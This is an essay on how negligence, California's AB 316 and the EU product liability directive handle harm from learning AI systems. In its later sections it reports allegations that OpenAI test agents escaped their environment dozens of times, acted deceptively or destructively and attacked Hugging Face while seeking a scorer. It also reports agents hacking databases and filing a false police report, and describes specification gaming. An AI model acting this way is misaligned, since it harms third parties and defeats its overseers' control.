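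One objection is that unpredictability comes from the nature of complex systems and the limits of what designers can know. Abungu answers that developers could still choose designs that reduce it. Another is that AI companies spend a lot on making their models easier to understand, but Abungu regards this as repairing problems the companies created by putting performance first. A third is that the whole industry builds systems this way, but courts have long held that a company can be careless even when it follows industry custom.

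The argument is convincing about leeway, because the hybrid's designers could have programmed the software never to start the engine in an empty car and chose not to. It is weaker about transparency, because even a planner with readable code can surprise its designers. It also shows why it may be fair for developers to pay, but not that they could have foreseen the harm.

Abungu would change only the law on duty, in cases where an autonomous AI agent injures somebody and the victim sues its developer. States such as Oregon effectively presume that a duty exists, and Abungu would not change their law. States such as Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty, but policy reasons can defeat the presumption. Abungu would accept such reasons only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. The biggest change would be in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the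 facts of each case. Courts there would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against what people intended).

In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's AI agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated this particular scheduling error. A judge who agreed could end the case before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's proposal, the patient's family would get past the duty stage because the agent had malfunctioned and the patient had died. They would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was closely enough related to what made its conduct careless.

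Abungu gives three reasons for treating negligence separately from product liability. Negligence is the most developed and widely available claim for personal injury, and it applies whether or not a court regards an AI system as a product. Foreseeability also has a different structural role in the tests for defective designs and warnings. And even if product liability becomes the main route for AI injuries, victims can still claim for negligence alongside it. Abungu accepts that the argument about abstraction choices might apply to defective products too, but does not work out how.

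The first reason matters more for the hospital's agent than for the hybrid. A car is plainly a product, while a court might treat software that a company runs for its customers as a service. Since *MacPherson*, car makers have also been unlikely to convince a court that they owe no duty to the people their cars injure.

The hybrid's maker would contest proximate cause more strongly, and Abungu would leave the rules on it unchanged. Abungu thinks these rules are fair to both sides because juries can consider all the evidence. But Abungu also lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons a claim can fail on proximate cause, and the manufacturer would plead exactly that. Weil's proposal would therefore help the family more.

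### Does "harm from misalignment" exclude anything?

The broader the description of an accident, the more probable it was. "The car hurts somebody" covers every case of "the car poisons somebody", so it is at least as likely. If the description is as broad as "something goes wrong", every injury from a product used by millions of people is foreseeable, because something almost certainly will go wrong. If the description includes every detail, no injury is foreseeable, because the probability of that exact accident is close to zero. Foreseeability can limit liability only if courts have some other reason to choose a description between these extremes.

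"Some harm from misalignment" describes how an injury happens but leaves open what the injury is. In *Hughes*, by contrast, the House of Lords required the type of injury, burns, to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. Misalignment would cover a poisoned family, a neighbour's seizure and a crushed hand. If courts used it as the category when deciding proximate cause, any injury caused by a robot's unwanted method would be foreseeable by definition, and the foreseeability requirement would exclude almost nothing.

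Abungu avoids this by using the category only to decide duty. Even there, it excludes purely financial losses, such as those of a shop whose pricing agent sells everything too cheaply. The victim must then prove carelessness, and a general expectation of trouble does not by itself identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that general foreseeability can help to establish a duty, but argues that it does not show how to divide fault among several defendants. In the hospital example, both the developer and the hospital could have foreseen that an agent would make mistakes, but a jury could not work out from that how much each should pay.

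The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a more basic objection to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that nobody can take precautions against something unforeseeable. Abungu replies that the change would also help victims get a hearing, and that developers might respond with general precautions such as more transparent models. Some precautions work even against methods nobody has listed. Calo recommends several, including virtual test environments and machines that check with a human before acting on an unexpected opportunity.

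Section 29 allows a middle course between the two extremes by tying the description to the precaution that the defendant left out. The court first asks what the manufacturer should have done, and then which dangers made that worth doing. A carbon monoxide sensor is worth fitting because exhaust can poison people, so poisoning is covered whatever started the engine, but the neighbour's seizure is not. Simulating nights in the garage is a harder case, since the purpose would be to look for dangers that nobody had thought of. A court could say that this purpose includes seizures, or that a reasonable manufacturer would have been looking only for fires and fumes. The choice of description would still matter, but the lawyers would be arguing about a precaution the manufacturer could have taken.

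Evidence of what the manufacturer knew would also matter. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product liability cases routinely use makers' internal risk assessments to show which hazards they knew or could have known about. It proposes using an AI system's predictions in a similar way. The hybrid's planner had presumably predicted that the engine would run for hours, and its records might show this. But if its model contained nothing about the air in the house, it would not have predicted the poisoning. Manufacturers might look less carefully for risks if their findings could be used against them. Courts can reduce this danger by holding them to what reasonable testing would have found.

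Each published accident also widens the range of foreseeable harms. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, after incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and did irreversible damage, organisations using such agents know or ought to know about this kind of harm. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and cannot excuse them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues more cautiously that individual users often cannot foresee the hundreds of decisions an agent may make after a single prompt, but that negligence may become more relevant as the dangers become better known.

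Such incidents make some harms more foreseeable than others. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer of software agents would find it difficult to argue that an agent's break-in was unforeseeable. The attack doesn't make harm from exhaust fumes more foreseeable to a car maker, but Calo's story about the garage, in print since 2018, could be used against the maker of a real hybrid.

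## Do courts and statutes excuse harm from an unexpected method?

A manufacturer that did not foresee an accident may try to blame the machine. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, although they may still argue that nobody could have foreseen it. In the European Union, rules that apply from 9 December 2026 make both arguments much harder for manufacturers to use. Courts have not yet decided how broadly these laws apply, and the best-known recent lawsuits concern somewhat different questions.

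### What California's statute bars

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. It applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Subsection (b) bars the defendant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Subsection (c) allows any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, or that another person or entity was partly at fault.

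The hybrid's maker therefore could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that the car decided to start its engine. It could still argue that no reasonable designer would have expected the car to do this, because the statute bars only arguments about who acted, and this one is about what the designers could have known.

Legislators did not draw this line at the start, and the bill had no subsection (c) in May 2025. That month, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described how learning systems can act in ways their developers do not foresee. One of its examples was the boat that circled in a lagoon. The committee warned that such systems may strain legal principles that depend on foreseeability. It also quoted another committee's view that defendants might argue an AI "acted unforeseeably", and that the bill sought to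 rule out this argument.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked creating strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail anyway.

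By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a narrower objection, recorded in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). They accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The committee answered that victims would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could still present evidence in reply. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The enacted version names causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, the subjects the opponents had listed, so they seem to have got most of what they asked for in June.

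The statute's remaining effect is less clear. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), expected that removing the defence might improve plaintiffs' chances and encourage more lawsuits. That prediction fits poorly with the Assembly committee's view that the defence would have failed anyway, and it predates the September amendment.

The statute could matter when a jury divides the blame. Suppose a jury values the harm to the hybrid's family at $40 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the car's software and 40% to its maker. If the maker had to pay only its own share, the family would collect $16 million, because the software has no money. The statute lets defendants present evidence about the fault of another "person or entity". Presumably a car's software is neither, so the maker couldn't use this provision to blame it, but could still blame a careless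 mechanic or a supplier.

Arguments about superseding cause will be more difficult. The maker might claim that the car's choice was an unforeseeable event that broke the link between the missing carbon monoxide sensor and the deaths. Subsection (c) allows arguments about causation and foreseeability, but this one is very close to claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not settle whether the maker can make this argument. One sensible reading would let the maker show that the chain of events was unforeseeable, but not let it treat the car's choice as the independent act of a stranger.

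### Air Canada's chatbot

Both committees cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an example of a company trying to blame its AI. In 2022, Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot before travelling to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the application because its policy required applications before the flight. It argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to a page with the correct policy. In 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

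The Senate Judiciary Committee repeated a news report that Air Canada had called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". The extract in the Assembly committee's analysis shows that the phrase came from the tribunal's summary of the airline's position. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

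The decision suggests that courts will be reluctant to excuse companies that blame their software. It is much weaker evidence about how courts would treat unexpected methods, because a chatbot getting a refund policy wrong is an ordinary failure, and the tribunal did not need to decide whether the airline could have foreseen it. The decision also came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, which cannot bind courts in California or anywhere else.

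### Europe's rules for products that learn

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under both sets of rules, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective but not that its manufacturer was careless. The new directive covers products that companies first sell or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this from "after 9 December", which had left products first sold on 9 December outside both sets of rules.

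Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state misses this deadline, victims there cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company under general EU law. Courts in that state must instead interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of the national law allows. A family might then have to rely partly on rules from the 1980s for an accident involving a car sold in 2027.

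Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it comes inside a machine or runs on the supplier's servers. In the United States, a court might still treat the hospital's scheduling agent in Abungu's example as a service. The directive treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

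Makers of defective components can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The supplier of the hybrid's battery software, for example, could be liable unless it proved that the defect came from the car's design or the car maker's instructions. The relatives would not have to work out where the defect came from before suing, because they could recover the full amount from any liable company.

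Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to Recital 32, one of the numbered paragraphs before the directive's articles, people may legitimately expect manufacturers to design software so that it prevents hazardous behaviour. Under the same recital, a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

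The directive's articles make a maker liable only if its product is defective, and that recital only helps courts interpret them. Read alone, the recital would make the hybrid's maker liable for almost anything harmful that the car learned to do. A car that poisons a sleeping household is clearly defective, because it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. But suppose a car learns to brake a little earlier on wet roads, and an inattentive driver runs into the back of it. The unexpected braking helped to cause the harm, but the car may still have been as safe as anyone was entitled to expect.

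A warning would not help the maker much either. According to the recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect of its product, so a manual that mentions exhaust fumes would not make the hybrid safe enough.

### Habits that a machine learns after sale

In many product cases, the relatives would have difficulty because the hybrid learned its charging habit after it left the factory. The directive normally exempts a manufacturer that shows the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The exemption does not apply if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. The recitals mention machine-learning algorithms. A company that can update its cars over the internet therefore could not avoid liability by showing that the hybrid learned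 its habit in the owners' garage.

In some cases, learning could turn the car into a new product for legal purposes. The recitals treat a product that has changed substantially through continuous learning as if it went on the market when the change happened. Where other safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, increases the risk or changes the nature of the hazard.

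A hybrid car that starts running as a generator at night might meet both conditions. This would matter because the right to compensation usually expires ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial change starts a new ten-year period. If the car learned to do this in its ninth year, the maker could face claims until the car's nineteenth year because it had not foreseen the change.

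### How victims can prove a defect

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The relatives in the hybrid car case might find this hard, since they have neither the software nor the training records. If they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's logs.

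The directive also requires courts to presume in some cases that a product was defective, unless the manufacturer disproves it. They must do so if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction.

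The hybrid is a harder case than the bottle. Its engine, battery and planner all worked, and the software improved the score its designers had chosen, so the maker would deny that anything had malfunctioned. The relatives would answer that a parked car that starts itself and fills a house with fumes has malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. Specification gaming will often raise this dispute over what counts as a malfunction.

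If the relatives can't establish a malfunction, and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, they need only show that a defect is likely. The same applies to the causal link. They don't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult. Once they have established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect, as carbon monoxide poisoning would be here.

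### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer's most direct way to plead surprise is the development-risk defence. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the designers' own knowledge and their surprise at the accident do not matter.

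The directive also requires the manufacturer to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, so the manufacturer would be liable if the evidence were evenly balanced. In an American negligence case, the relatives would lose if the evidence on foreseeability were evenly balanced.

The defence depends on how generally the defect is described. The maker would probably describe it as a habit, learned from one family's driving, of charging at night when nobody has plugged the car in. It would argue that no test before the sale could have revealed what this car would learn in this house. The relatives would describe the defect as software that can run the engine in an enclosed space with nobody in the car. An engineer could have discovered that from the list of controls, without predicting what the car would do on any particular night.

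The relatives' description seems closer to recital 32, which concerns how manufacturers design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. If courts accept that description, the defence will rarely protect the maker of a learning machine whose dangers are familiar. The defence could succeed if the danger was unknown to science. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to loosen dust with an ultrasonic tone, and researchers might discover only years later that the tone damages hearing.

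The defence could fail even on the maker's description, because engineers could simulate a closed garage. The test is whether the defect was discoverable, which may be stricter than the American test of what reasonable testing would have found. Under the recitals, the test also covers knowledge from the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. A behaviour that was undiscoverable on the day of sale might have been easy to spot three weeks later in logs from thousands of cars. A maker that could have read those logs and sent out an update would have trouble proving that the defect was undiscoverable.

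Member states can also narrow the defence. A state that already holds manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state may introduce a new such rule only for specific categories of product, and the rule must be proportionate and serve a public interest such as safety or health. The state must send the Commission its proposal and then wait up to six months. A state could perhaps remove the defence for household robots that keep learning, but probably not for all software.

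### Which losses does the directive cover?

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for some kinds of loss. These limits matter for software agents, which can do a great deal of damage without injuring anyone. The table shows how the directive's rules apply to accidents described earlier and to two new examples, assuming in each case that the product was defective.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
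|---|---|---|
| The deaths in the hybrid's garage | Yes | Death and personal injury |
| A seizure caused by a car flashing its headlights | Yes | Personal injury |
| Family photographs that a home assistant deletes | Yes, unless the family can restore them free of charge | Destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
| The hybrid itself, if its engine catches fire | No | Damage to the defective product |
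| Moffatt's missing discount | No | Purely financial loss |
| A shop's losses when its pricing agent sells too cheaply | No | Purely financial loss, and a company cannot claim |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | No | A company cannot claim |

Privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability under the directive by themselves either. If a robot butler filmed a visitor, or turned one away because of race, that person would have to rely on other laws. People can still bring other claims under national law, such as negligence or breach of contract, where the older questions about foreseeability remain.

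A court may reduce compensation because the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. The hybrid's maker might therefore argue that the owners should have plugged it in. But if a defective self-driving car hit a pedestrian after a prankster swerved at it, as in Kowert's example, the maker would still owe the pedestrian the full amount.

### The dispute over new AI liability rules

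The Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the attack on Hugging Face revived the argument in a European Parliament debate that October.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese member from the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

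The charger comparison supports the directive lawmakers have already passed better than it supports a new one. If a defect in a household robot injures somebody, its maker will be liable much as the charger's maker would be. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act mainly regulates companies and does not give injured people a general right to compensation. The gap is in cases like Hugging Face's, where a company suffers the loss and the software may never have gone on sale. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing addresses part of that gap.

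Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea since the attack. Altman's framework would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would depend on a known ability of the model, so nobody would have to predict how the model might use it.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Its next paragraph says the same models "do not behave predictably".

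These allegations are compatible. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks, and that it tested them without safeguards that it uses in its public products. On that account, OpenAI could foresee that its agents might attack somebody, even though it could not have predicted whom they would attack or that they would be looking for information about a scorer. The agents' unpredictability gave OpenAI more reason to isolate and watch them.

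The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed evidence in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of those incidents were public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Repeated incidents like these would be strong evidence of foreseeability, though those after July came too late to warn of the attack.

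But a court may never have to decide what OpenAI could have foreseen. The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, not for product liability or negligence. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. The state could win part of its case by showing that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, even if no one could have predicted what the agents would do.

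The state wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.75 million for each of the two OpenAI entities. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The orders may matter more than the penalty to a company of OpenAI's size.

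OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and its work with the attorney general's office. His complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but it would be a risky answer on foreseeability, because OpenAI could have anticipated a problem that every major lab has identified.

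OpenAI also could not easily blame the agents. If it tried, the state would probably cite AB 316. OpenAI might respond that the statute covers harm "to the plaintiff", and that the plaintiff here is the people of California, not Hugging Face.

Other developers face a similar claim. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It alleges that AI agents have tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, which few people would have predicted.

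### Benavides v. Tesla

The *Benavides* case is closer to the hybrid's, because a car killed someone and the victims sued its manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone, bent down to find it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

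In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). Tesla's 33% share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the other $200 million was punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

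Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $129 million.

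The verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly liable even when it blames the driver more, but it shows very little about unexpected methods. Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic, lane-keeping assistance and collision warnings. It did not find a new way to reach a goal, and the danger that a driver will rely on such a system and stop watching the road is well known. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by defence lawyers at WSHB, points out that the judge's pretrial rulings relied heavily on existing Florida product liability law.

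Another case might have tested how a company's advertising affects its liability. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck. The lawsuit claimed that Tesla's marketing had led him to believe the car would drive itself, and the judge found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading. Tesla answered that the driver had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. Tesla settled before a jury could decide, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Settlements like this are one reason there are so few rulings on what manufacturers of automated cars owe their customers.

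The *Benavides* appeal could still help the hybrid's maker. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that the verdict would expand product liability by imposing a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The relatives' best claim against the hybrid's maker is that it left out a carbon monoxide sensor, which other car makers may not fit either. If the appeals court accepts the Chamber's argument, that claim could be harder to win in Florida, even if the relatives can prove the poisoning was foreseeable.

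## Who should pay when nobody could have foreseen the harm?

Under the European directive, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm that nobody foresaw. In an American negligence case, the victim may have to bear the same loss. Choosing between these rules raises the moral question of whether anybody deserves blame for what a learning machine does, and the practical question of how each rule would change what manufacturers do.

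### The responsibility gap

People usually blame a driver who runs somebody over, but not if the brakes failed without warning, because the driver had lost control of the car. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applies similar reasoning to machines that learn. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that neither can, in principle, predict what a learning machine will do, so neither can be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

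It is too strong to say that manufacturers can't predict the behaviour "in principle", since they can run a copy of the software. But the argument still holds if they often can't predict it in practice. The hybrid's maker, for example, could not have known how one family would drive.

One reply is that somebody chose to release the machine. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, points out that unpredictability alone need not prevent liability, because the law could hold people responsible for introducing it. The hybrid's designers chose to let the car learn and gave it control of the engine, even though they did not control what it learned in the garage. Similarly, a tiger's keeper has to pay for the injuries if it escapes and bites someone, despite having no control over whom it bites.

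Whether a company deserves blame for releasing a machine depends on how reasonable the decision was. A company that skipped obvious tests deserves some blame. But suppose a company tests its driverless cars for years and sells them only once they kill half as many people as human drivers do. That was a good decision, and it would be strange to blame the company because one car later did something nobody expected.

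The company could still owe the victims money. A dinner guest who trips and breaks a lamp usually offers to pay for it, even if nobody blames them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. The argument is convincing for compensation, because strict liability already makes people pay without blaming them. Relatives may also want somebody to explain what happened and prevent a repeat, and a manufacturer can do both without being at fault.

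Matthias later put more weight on power, arguing in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that society will not close the gap without confronting the biggest technology companies and wealthy people who can afford to break the rules. A law that makes manufacturers responsible will achieve little if the largest ones can ignore it.

### Why might a manufacturer prefer not to know?

Liability rules also affect how hard manufacturers look for dangers. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that the companies that could discover it with time and money currently have the least incentive to do so.

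People predict one another partly by assuming that others share their common sense, and they tend to assume the same about machines. In one of Rane's examples, software learned to recognise photographs of wolves very well, but it relied on the snow in the background. Someone who had seen only its successes would have had no reason to expect it to fail on a photograph of a wolf indoors. Its developers could have found the problem by testing it on pictures without snow.

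Manufacturers also control much of the evidence. Rane notes that in the *Benavides* case, Tesla long maintained that it did not have the data showing the cause of the crash, until the victims' side hired a forensic expert to recover it. But Rane overstates the secrecy by writing that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. Anthropic publishes such tests in its system cards, and OpenAI did so in its account of the attack on Hugging Face. Still, the companies largely choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

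An example shows how the incentive works. A company's robot has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. The company could halve that risk by running a yearly test that costs $30,000, including the cost of acting on the result. The test is worth running because it would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year. The table shows what the company would expect to pay each year under two liability rules.

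| Liability rule | Does the company test? | Cost of the test | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only for risks it knows about | No | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Liable only for risks it knows about | Yes | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Strictly liable | No | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Strictly liable | Yes | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |

Under the first rule, running the test leaves the company $80,000 worse off, because it pays for the test and then becomes liable for the remaining risk. Under strict liability, running the test saves the company $20,000.

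Negligence law can still make a company pay for harm it did not foresee, because failing to test can itself be negligent. Under Learned Hand's formula, a company should run a test that costs $30,000 and prevents $50,000 of expected harm. If courts always noticed when the test had been skipped, a company with an untested robot would pay $100,000 a year in expected damages. If it ran the test and acted on the result, it would have taken reasonable care and would pay only the $30,000.

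Courts won't always notice, though. A victim has to identify a test that nobody ran and show what it would have found. If victims succeed 20% of the time, the company expects to pay only $20,000 a year for staying ignorant, which is less than the cost of the test. On these figures, it will test only if victims succeed more than 30% of the time. The relatives in the hybrid case could easily name the missing test, which was to leave the car unplugged for a night. The neighbour who had a seizure because a car flashed its headlights to warm its battery would find this much harder.

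Economists have reached similar conclusions. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Steven Shavell's 1992 finding that strict liability leads people to learn as much about their risks as they should. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether courts consider the decision to stay ignorant or only the care taken afterwards.

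Strict liability has less effect on a company that cannot pay in full. Suppose the company in the example has only $2 million. It would expect to pay $20,000 a year without the test and $10,000 with it, so spending $30,000 on the test would save it only $10,000. A start-up might therefore leave a dangerous robot untested even under strict liability.

### Making the manufacturer pay

The simplest proposal is to make manufacturers strictly liable for all the harm their robots cause, even harm nobody could have foreseen. This goes further than American product liability, which usually requires a defect and often some foreseeability. Victims would get compensation without having to prove what a reasonable designer would have known, and manufacturers would have a reason to look for dangers, but robots would cost more.

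In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that strict liability makes sense when one party is best placed to weigh a risk against the cost of avoiding it, which for ordinary products is usually the manufacturer. But if a robot's behaviour is truly unpredictable, the manufacturer may know no more about the risk than anyone else, and holding it liable will not make the behaviour foreseeable.

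This is a good objection where no affordable test would reveal the danger. In other cases it is mistaken, because the manufacturer could find out more than it knows. On the day of sale, the hybrid's maker may know no more than the owners about what the car will learn, but only the maker can simulate thousands of nights or compare the logs of thousands of cars.

Asaro worries more that useful robots might never reach the market. A company facing a large and uncertain risk might not sell one, and strict liability could limit the industry to large companies in profitable areas such as driverless cars. Keepers of wild animals such as tigers are strictly liable, while ordinary rules apply to domesticated animals. Asaro doubts that the law could divide robots in the same way, because a robot that keeps learning might not stay domesticated.

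*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. People who operate a robot carelessly pay for the accidents this causes, and careless victims may bear their own losses. If neither the operator nor the victim was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. Under this rule, the manufacturer would pay for the death of the guest in the hybrid's spare room if neither the guest nor the owners had been careless. The proposal doesn't cover the owners' deaths, because the owners were both operators and victims. The paper leaves such cases to ordinary product liability.

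The main reason for the rule is that courts cannot easily tell how much a manufacturer should have spent on safety research. In the paper's model, the expected loss from accidents is

*wzpL*/*r*

where *w* and *z* measure how much the operator and the potential victim do the things that could lead to an accident, *p* is the chance of an accident given how careful they are, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *r* is what the manufacturer spends on research. Suppose this comes to $16 million divided by the number of millions spent. Spending $2 million leaves $8 million of expected losses, a total of $10 million. Spending $4 million leaves $4 million, a total of $8 million, and spending $8 million leaves $2 million, a total of $10 million again. The best choice is $4 million. A court would struggle to work this out, but a manufacturer that pays for both the research and the accidents has every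 reason to.

In a competitive market, a manufacturer whose robots cause fewer accidents could charge less, so buyers would tend to choose safer robots even if they knew nothing about safety. Manufacturers would also want to install recorders that could prove an operator's carelessness, which victims often find hard to prove.

Under this rule, careful operators pay nothing for accidents, so they may use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could charge for each kilometre a car drives or each operation a surgical robot performs, and set the fee to match the risk. They acknowledge that nobody has tried the rule in practice. The rule also depends on a human operator having some control over the robot. Without such an operator, the manufacturer is strictly liable unless the victim was careless.

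A more serious problem is that the residual rule makes a careless operator bear the whole loss. In *Benavides*, the jury blamed both the driver and Tesla. Under the residual rule alone, the driver would have owed everything, and the victims could have collected only what he and his insurer could pay. Ordinary product liability could still apply if the victims proved a defect, but for accidents with shared causes, the residual rule would add little to existing law.

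Shavell has proposed a different version of strict liability for automated vehicles, in which damages go to the state. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would go uncompensated and have no reason to sue. Without lawsuits, manufacturers would have less to fear from the rule.

### Rewarding manufacturers that look for dangers

Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaves in ways people would not expect, unless the companies that make or use the system show otherwise. Courts would also presume that AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously harm people. Rane compares the approach to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets courts infer negligence from some accidents when the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury.

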